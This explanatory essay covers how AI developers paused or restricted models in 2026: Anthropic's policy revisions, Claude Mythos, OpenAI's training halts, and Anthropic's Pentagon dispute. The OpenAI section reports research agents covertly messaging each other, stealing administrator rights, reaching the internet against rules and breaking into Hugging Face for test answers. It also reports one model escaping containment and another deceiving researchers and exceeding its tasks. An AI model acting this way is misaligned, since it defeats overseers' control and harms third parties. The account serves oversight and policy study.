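The two remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In February this meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until it matches them.

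Neither duty covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy to deal with that situation, and it is probably where a pause would matter most. Some unconditional commitments remain, such as maintaining at least the existing level 3 protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by saying that its models add little to the danger other companies already create, both the board and the Trust must approve its risk report. This approval power is the closest thing to a direct veto over development that the Trust is publicly known to have. It is narrow because the trustees approve a report, not a release, and the people who write the report initially judge how much the justification depends on the danger from other companies.

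### Reports, reviews and later versions

The new risk reports must cover what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. They give outsiders more to challenge than the old policy did. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include that models might be better at covert behaviour, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

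Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they have 30 days to comment publicly. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, so a release could go ahead before they finish. They have no power to block a release. In October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

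Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Such a schedule can push managers to fund safety work, but missing a goal doesn't delay a model.

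Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. It also gave the Trust the right to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In May the company redefined its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the February version, a model had to be able to help significantly with a weapons project, and it now has to be able to replace the scarce experts the project needs.

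Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, changed the threshold for automated AI research again. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. If progress would have halved because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI tools kept it at its old speed, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The company argues that runaway acceleration is what matters, which is reasonable, but the definition also determines when the duties to delay can apply.

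The July version also lets Anthropic show the complete risk report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all regular-clearance staff received it. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. Fewer people can now notice if the public version omits something important.

Version 3.4 of the policy was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that shortly before its stock market listing in November, the company said it had activated part of the policy. Under the current text, crossing a threshold triggers further safeguards and reviews but doesn't by itself stop any work.

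### The problem of pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

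An example with invented numbers shows how two companies can both want to pause and still carry on, because each would pause only if the other did.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10 for each | 0 for A, 7 for B |
| A carries on | 7 for A, 0 for B | 4 for each |

Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability p. Pausing is worth 10p to A, and carrying on is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Pausing is better only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will pause, both carry on and get 4, although each would have got 10 if both had paused.

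More competitors make this harder. If A has one rival, an 85% chance that the rival will pause is enough for A to pause too. But if A has four rivals, each with an independent 85% chance of pausing, and needs all of them to stop, the chance falls to 52% and A does not pause.

In the two-company example, a binding promise by A would solve the problem. B would know that A was going to pause, and would pause too, because a joint pause is worth 10 to B and carrying on alone is worth 7. But if carrying on alone were worth 12 to B, it would carry on whatever A did, and A's promise would leave A with nothing. Anthropic's argument depends on at least one serious competitor being willing to carry on even if Anthropic were certain to pause. That may well be true, but the policy contains no evidence about how any particular competitor would respond. If the others would pause once they knew Anthropic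 would, giving up the promise made a joint pause less likely.

Critics object that Anthropic can release itself from its promise. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained in October 2026 that the revision had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In a long public reply, which Mowshowitz summarises, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

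The revision is good evidence for the critics. If the board can rewrite a promise when keeping it looks burdensome, neither competitors nor the public can rely on it. Here the board revised the promise before keeping it had become a burden. This is what one would expect from Schelling's analysis, since Anthropic had staked its reputation on the promise but had signed no contract that anyone else could enforce.

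The old promise still had some value, because Anthropic could not drop it without publishing a new text, and the change damaged its reputation. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), for example, counts the weakened pledge among the company's contradictions. Legislators and other developers had also copied the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

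One can also defend the new commitments as more believable, because Anthropic has promised to delay mainly when delaying would do it little harm, but that also makes them less of a constraint. They also require strong evidence about competitors' private work, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. If every company waited for such evidence, none would pause first.

Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. In October 2026 it added to its roadmap a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A law could give each company the assurance about the others that A and B lack.

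### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it would not make the model generally available, and announced no plans for a commercial release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the company published a 244-page description of the model's abilities and risks, the first time it had done so for a model it did not put on sale.

The reason was cybersecurity. Mythos was unusually good at finding security holes in software and working out how to exploit them, and Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown ones in critical infrastructure. A draft announcement that leaked beforehand warned of coming models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps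 to less careful developers, and wanted defenders to fix their systems first.

Anthropic therefore gave a group of companies access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic said that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants would otherwise pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

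The February policy doesn't appear to have required any of this. Its four danger thresholds cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons projects, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks by users. Still, Anthropic's actions resemble the 2023 rule for deployment, under which a model can't be deployed until its safeguards are ready.

By 12 June the company had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Stan describes as releasing the withheld model after all. That day, a Commerce Department order took both models offline. In its response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it, two governments' testers and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal method of defeating them. Access began to return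 on 1 July, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026).

So the public waited about two months after the April announcement. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, a figure that presumably starts when the company first had a working model.

The cost of the delay is uncertain. Amodei listed the delay among the safety decisions that he called "very costly to us commercially", but there seems to be no public estimate of the lost sales. The $100 million in credits is a poor measure, because credits cost Anthropic only what it spends on running the model, probably less than the list price. Strict safeguards caused a smaller problem later, when many Fable users complained that they blocked too much.

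Anthropic had other reasons to limit access. The partners were large potential customers, and a cyberattack carried out with Mythos could have hurt the company badly. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices Amodei lists were real, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make them. He doesn't say whether Mythos was one of those cases.

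The episode is still decent evidence that a developer will give up some revenue without a binding promise to do so, though the circumstances were favourable. Anthropic described Mythos as its most capable model yet and thought that others would need time to catch up, so customers who wanted those abilities couldn't buy them from a competitor. Its position was close to that of a company with a clear lead, which the new policy would require to delay anyway.

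Anthropic also gave up less than the 2023 policy could have required. It limited sales but kept developing models, and had two new ones ready by June. Later that year, OpenAI went further and paused some of its training.

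## OpenAI pauses its own training and holds back a model, 2026

OpenAI halted some of its own research twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September. It also decided against releasing a model it had planned to launch in October. The first halt came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. At least three times before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had noticed trouble when stopping would have been much less disruptive, but each time the work carried on or soon restarted.

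### Missed chances before the break-in

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. The models worked as agents on isolated machines, and in many experiments they were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file asked other agents for it by leaving a note in an internal store of software packages. Agents were soon exchanging messages there, and by 26 May some had found a way onto the internet.

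An internal team noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whether it had authority to halt a training run. The leaders who handled a security incident in the same software store on 5 July still did not know that the message board existed.

The clearest chance came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other machines. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on-call staff then advised that stopping the test run "was not required".

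These responders knew a good deal and were evidently in a position to recommend a stop. If OpenAI had halted this one test, it would have lost some results and perhaps a few days. But the responders seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over the store the evening before. They discovered this only after another alert eight days later. Alarms are also easy to explain away during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to attack software.

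Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the store. This time responders found the stolen administrator rights, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store with the known holes closed. The work had already stopped, so someone only had to refuse to restart it until OpenAI understood what the agents had been doing. But the leaders in charge treated the problem as a security flaw to repair, and they did not know what the team had seen in May or what the responders had seen in June. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

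By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not use it in these tests. It now calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had by then improved the monitors on this kind of behaviour.

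Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they matched stolen credentials with Hugging Face's. They stopped the test and told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part publicly on 21 July. Tom's Hardware put the delay in telling Hugging Face at ten days, though for most of that time OpenAI didn't know it was involved.

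Even then, carrying out the stop took more than a week. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July they found and shut down another, little-used version, which shows that staff can fully carry out an order to stop a model only if they know everywhere it is running.

Nearly everything known about the missed chances comes from OpenAI. It commissioned METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the incident, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the sightings in May, the advice of 27 June and the response of 5 July. OpenAI also published two accounts of its own on the same day, which differ slightly in how much blame it accepts. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could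 have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter post that they "should have".

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so these rights were probably vague before. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

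### What OpenAI halted, and for how long

News reports often merged several decisions into one pause. They had different triggers and covered different work.

| Work affected | Trigger | How long it stopped | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | Varied, with some work still paused in late August | A separate review of each kind of work |
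| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The break-in and early evidence about Astra, a coming model | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger defences and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | A research model's escape on 20 September | 20 September to 1 October | Validated fixes and further attempts to break the defences |
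| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Bad behaviour in internal tests | Open-ended, confirmed on 28 September | Unclear |

On 28 July Altman told a podcast audience that OpenAI might need to pace its development, Forkast reported. OpenAI formally announced the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described it in the past tense. The pause covered only reinforcement learning for models intended for release, though Fortune (2026) headlined it as a pause in AI training. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

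Forkast wrote that a leading laboratory had stopped its largest training effort for the first time. OpenAI itself said that its largest *planned* run remained on hold, which sounds more like a postponement than an interruption. Forkast also linked that run to Astra, but OpenAI let the run go ahead on 28 August and released Astra six days later, so the run was probably mostly for something else.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level of risk in its safety policy. Three days later Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its work on the model but would eventually release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to receive that label. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6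 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's policy permits that sequence. According to Fortune (2026), the company promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune also quoted experts who thought the models in the July break-in might already have reached that level. OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached it and when the safeguards are good enough to proceed. In August it slowed down before it had formally declared anything Critical, which was more cautious than the policy required.

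The September halt was broader. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

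If the alert was of the most severe kind, the August rule called for a pause within about half an hour, unless staff could show that it was a false alarm. Detection time had fallen from days in July to minutes, but stopping the training still took hours. This was a poor start for a rule OpenAI had announced about a month earlier. OpenAI decided to start a new model instead of resuming training of that one, and has since built a central system for halting jobs quickly.

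On 23 October OpenAI announced that training had resumed without internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had used its strongest models to attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI was sensible to look for these weaknesses, and finding so many suggests that the earlier repairs would not have lasted.

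The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, concerned a product rather than the safety of the laboratory. The model was due in October and expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision on Monday 28 September. Some outlets called the model cancelled, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) is more careful, since a company that holds off on a release can still change its mind.

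It isn't known who personally ordered each halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI briefed the committee regularly after the break-in, but there is no public sign that the committee had to use its power to halt a release in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman heads the leadership that made these decisions, and probably none of the halts could have lasted if he had opposed them.

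### What stopping cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the cost. Its most specific estimate is that monitoring takes roughly 20 additional units of computing power for every 100 used to run the monitored models. That expense continues after a pause ends. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass it directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

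Customers noticed little. GPT-6 Astra came out less than four weeks after OpenAI first suspected it was Critical, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, calling it a "generational leap". Two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed in the week before 29 September, apparently while OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. A halt to training hurts a company's business later, when its next model is delayed. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a more immediate sacrifice, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it.

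Rivals did not follow OpenAI's pause. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page risk report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites Axios reporters who described OpenAI as the one to "blink first", a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, may have been right about its own safeguards, but it kept working while OpenAI paused. Six months earlier, Anthropic had cited this same situation as its reason for dropping its promise to pause alone.

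OpenAI's staff did not revolt as they had in 2023. The departures that made news in October were the dismissals of three safety researchers, not resignations by engineers whose work had stopped. Investors' reaction is harder to establish because OpenAI had no public share price. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reason to avoid both a long halt and another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

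Sceptics suspected that OpenAI was seeking publicity. After its disclosure, several laboratories revealed similar incidents, and CPO Magazine commented that it almost looked like a marketing campaign. The magazine added that independent tests, including by Britain's national cybersecurity agency, had confirmed that such models often misbehave when developers reduce their safeguards. The break-in also led to a Senate investigation of OpenAI, which counts against the publicity explanation. But calling a model dangerous also suggests that it is capable, and two days after OpenAI labelled Astra Critical, Brockman welcomed reporters to the age of artificial general intelligence.

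Other critics thought OpenAI was short of computing capacity and was presenting a pause it needed anyway as a principled choice. A pause does free chips, and OpenAI was about to launch a large model that would need many of them. This may explain why OpenAI could tolerate a two-week pause, but it explains the rest of the company's behaviour less well. A company that only wanted to save computing power would hardly have added a 20% monitoring overhead or sent staff to rebuild its research network, and it would have had no reason to withhold a model that was nearly ready to earn money.

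### Sharing the cost with rivals

In September Altman backed Amodei's call to slow development so that safeguards could catch up, and raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals. In the two-company example in the previous section, both companies carried on because neither was sure enough that the other would pause. An agreement that each expected the other to keep would remove that doubt.

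A joint pause would also create a legal problem. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products can draw scrutiny under competition law, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for slowing down had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The lawsuit is a form of retaliation, unlike the Senate investigation, which concerned the break-in. A company that pauses alone avoids this legal risk but may lose ground to its competitors.

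OpenAI's later proposals rely more on common rules than on a common pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI called that an aspiration.

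*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a broader plan that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had published by 1 December. The plan would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit as confidence in safety grows. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, and that shared rules would let each laboratory know what its rivals had to do.

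Shared checks have an advantage over a joint pause because competitors don't all have to stop on the same day. The leader reaches a threshold first and waits there until it passes the check. Others can catch up in the meantime but can't overtake it without passing the same check. A safety test is probably also easier to defend in court than an agreement to stop work, though that would depend on the terms.

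The plan leaves open where the first threshold lies and what a developer must do to pass it. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. The measure is easy to compute and hard to dispute, provided that everyone uses the same text and splits it into pieces in the same way.

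The perplexity score may miss what went wrong in July, however. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents increased during a reinforcement learning run that helped produce the research model. Such training can make a model much better at pursuing a goal without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so one model could be much harder to contain than another with the same perplexity. Presumably this is why OpenAI also wants other tests, and the choice of those tests would matter more than the perplexity score.

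It is also unclear who would enforce the checks. In its policy agenda, OpenAI promised to start a voluntary effort with other laboratories "with or without government support", and to seek international rules on when development should slow or stop. A voluntary scheme makes a rival more likely to pause but can't guarantee that it will, and a company that expected to fail a check could leave.

### When the chief executive is the one who stops

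A halt that Altman supported faced few of the dangers that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The engineers already took orders from him, the staff had not lost a popular leader, and Microsoft had no dismissed founder to hire. In the simple model from the first section, the chance *q* that such a halt holds is close to 1, so the formula reduces to whether the benefit B exceeds the cost C. Unlike the directors, Altman could decide whether a pause was worth it without having to predict how the staff would react.

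That makes his judgement of B and C decisive. He has strong reasons to see the drawbacks of stopping clearly, because he answers for the launch dates, the race with Anthropic and the planned share sale. The benefit of stopping is that it prevents an accident, and his view of that benefit depends on what others tell him. According to OpenAI, staff and security leaders made the decisions of May, June and early July and did not pass the warnings on. The chief executive's power to stop everything was no use while the people who saw the message board lacked the authority, or the inclination, to stop one test.

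The timing is another reason not to rely on Altman. The first halts came only after OpenAI had harmed another company and had to admit it. The September halt was better, since OpenAI's own alarm started the process and the company stopped far more than the one run that had gone wrong. But Altman and his colleagues still decided how long to wait and whether the repairs were good enough, and they resumed after 11 days.

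OpenAI's halts were voluntary, so they don't show whether the safety committee could have overruled a chief executive who wanted to continue. Suppose that on 1 October the committee had asked for another two months and Altman had refused. The committee could have cited its written powers, but Altman would have controlled the engineers and the schedule, and could have pointed to a competitor that wasn't pausing. The committee's authority is also less clear over training than over releases. The halts may still have strengthened its position slightly, because management can no longer plausibly claim that a two-week delay would ruin the company.

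## Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026

A developer can also try to block particular uses of a released model by writing limits into the customer's contract. Anthropic did this with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then told every federal agency to stop using Claude and declared the company a security risk. One court has struck down most of these measures, but another has upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military work.

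### The contract and the deadline

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited the two uses that Anthropic later refused to permit.

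Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, so its veto depended on the department keeping its word. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model that the department had already deployed. If an analyst had used Claude to sift through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor or the press.

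In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, which made it harder to grant Anthropic an exception.

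Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct essential production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

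The first threat was retaliation, and the second was a way to bypass the veto. Lin later pointed out that the two were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### Who should set the limits

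The government argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a commander who depends on several suppliers could face different private rules from each.

Officials also feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, pointed to an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested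 the department could call them in real time to request an exception to a limit.

If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the department had good reason to reject that arrangement, since a commander in an emergency can't wait for a company to answer the phone. The evidence about the operation is weaker, because Amodei told the department before the deadline that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

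Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On autonomous weapons, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that "existing law was not written to address", so some could be lawful and still violate people's rights. The company accepted that the department makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier.

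The reliability argument is more natural for a supplier to make, because a developer knows how its product fails, but it may stop applying as the models improve. The surveillance argument is about what the law ought to permit, and a company has no special authority on that question, though a business can normally decline a sale for moral reasons. The government's case about democratic control is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't justify making an agency that regulates housing finance stop using Claude.

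### Retaliation and replacement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help with it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

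The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, the Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending all use, and the nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo later published by the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor, and his remark doesn't show what terms OpenAI accepted. If the department followed Hegseth's January instruction, OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" wording, whatever technical safeguards came with it. If those safeguards don't block the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, its refusal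 may have changed only which company's model the military would use for them.

If the department had only replaced Anthropic, the company would have lost its contract and future military sales. Nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier. But the retaliation also covered civilian agencies and private companies whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. In an early ruling quoted by Fortune (2026), Lin wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", but the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic".

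### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the designations rested on different laws. The older law lets the department exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the designation under that law, along with challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The other designation relied on a 2018 procurement law that the government has rarely used, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under the 2018 law.

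On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the announcements and the designation under the older law. Her order returned Anthropic to its position before 27 February but did not require the department to buy from the company. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her ruling. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided the other case.

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. Its *Order* (2026) of 8 April refused to suspend the 2018-law designation while the court considered it, and granted Anthropic only a faster hearing. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover, even if it won. But they called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict.

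At that hearing, on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

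Much of Lin's reasoning relied on a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis supporting the designation. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. His reasons for calling the risk unacceptable included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation, a claim the government dropped during the case.

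Michael soon announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't go on using old versions forever. This gives Anthropic leverage, although the department tests every new model before deploying it and could refuse to install one.

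Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that the supplier replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

| Ruling in 2026 | What Anthropic regained | What it did not regain |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March, San Francisco: temporary block | Eligibility for civilian agencies' business, and contractors' freedom to deal with it | Any guarantee that the department would keep buying from it |
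| 8 April, Washington: no suspension | Nothing except a faster hearing | Military work, whether directly or as a subcontractor |
| 27 August, San Francisco: final judgment | Lasting protection from the government-wide ban and the boycott, and an end to the older-law designation | Customers who had already left, or freedom from the 2018-law designation |
| 25 September, Washington: designation upheld | Nothing | Military work, whether directly or as a subcontractor |

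The two courts largely agree about the statutes. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the older law. The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's criticism of the government. Katsas wrote that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

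Katsas's explanation could account for the military's own decision to stop using Claude, but not for a ban at the Treasury or a boycott by private firms, neither of which was before the court. Michael's memo also cites the publicity as one reason for the designation Katsas upheld, so it is hard to believe that the publicity played no part.

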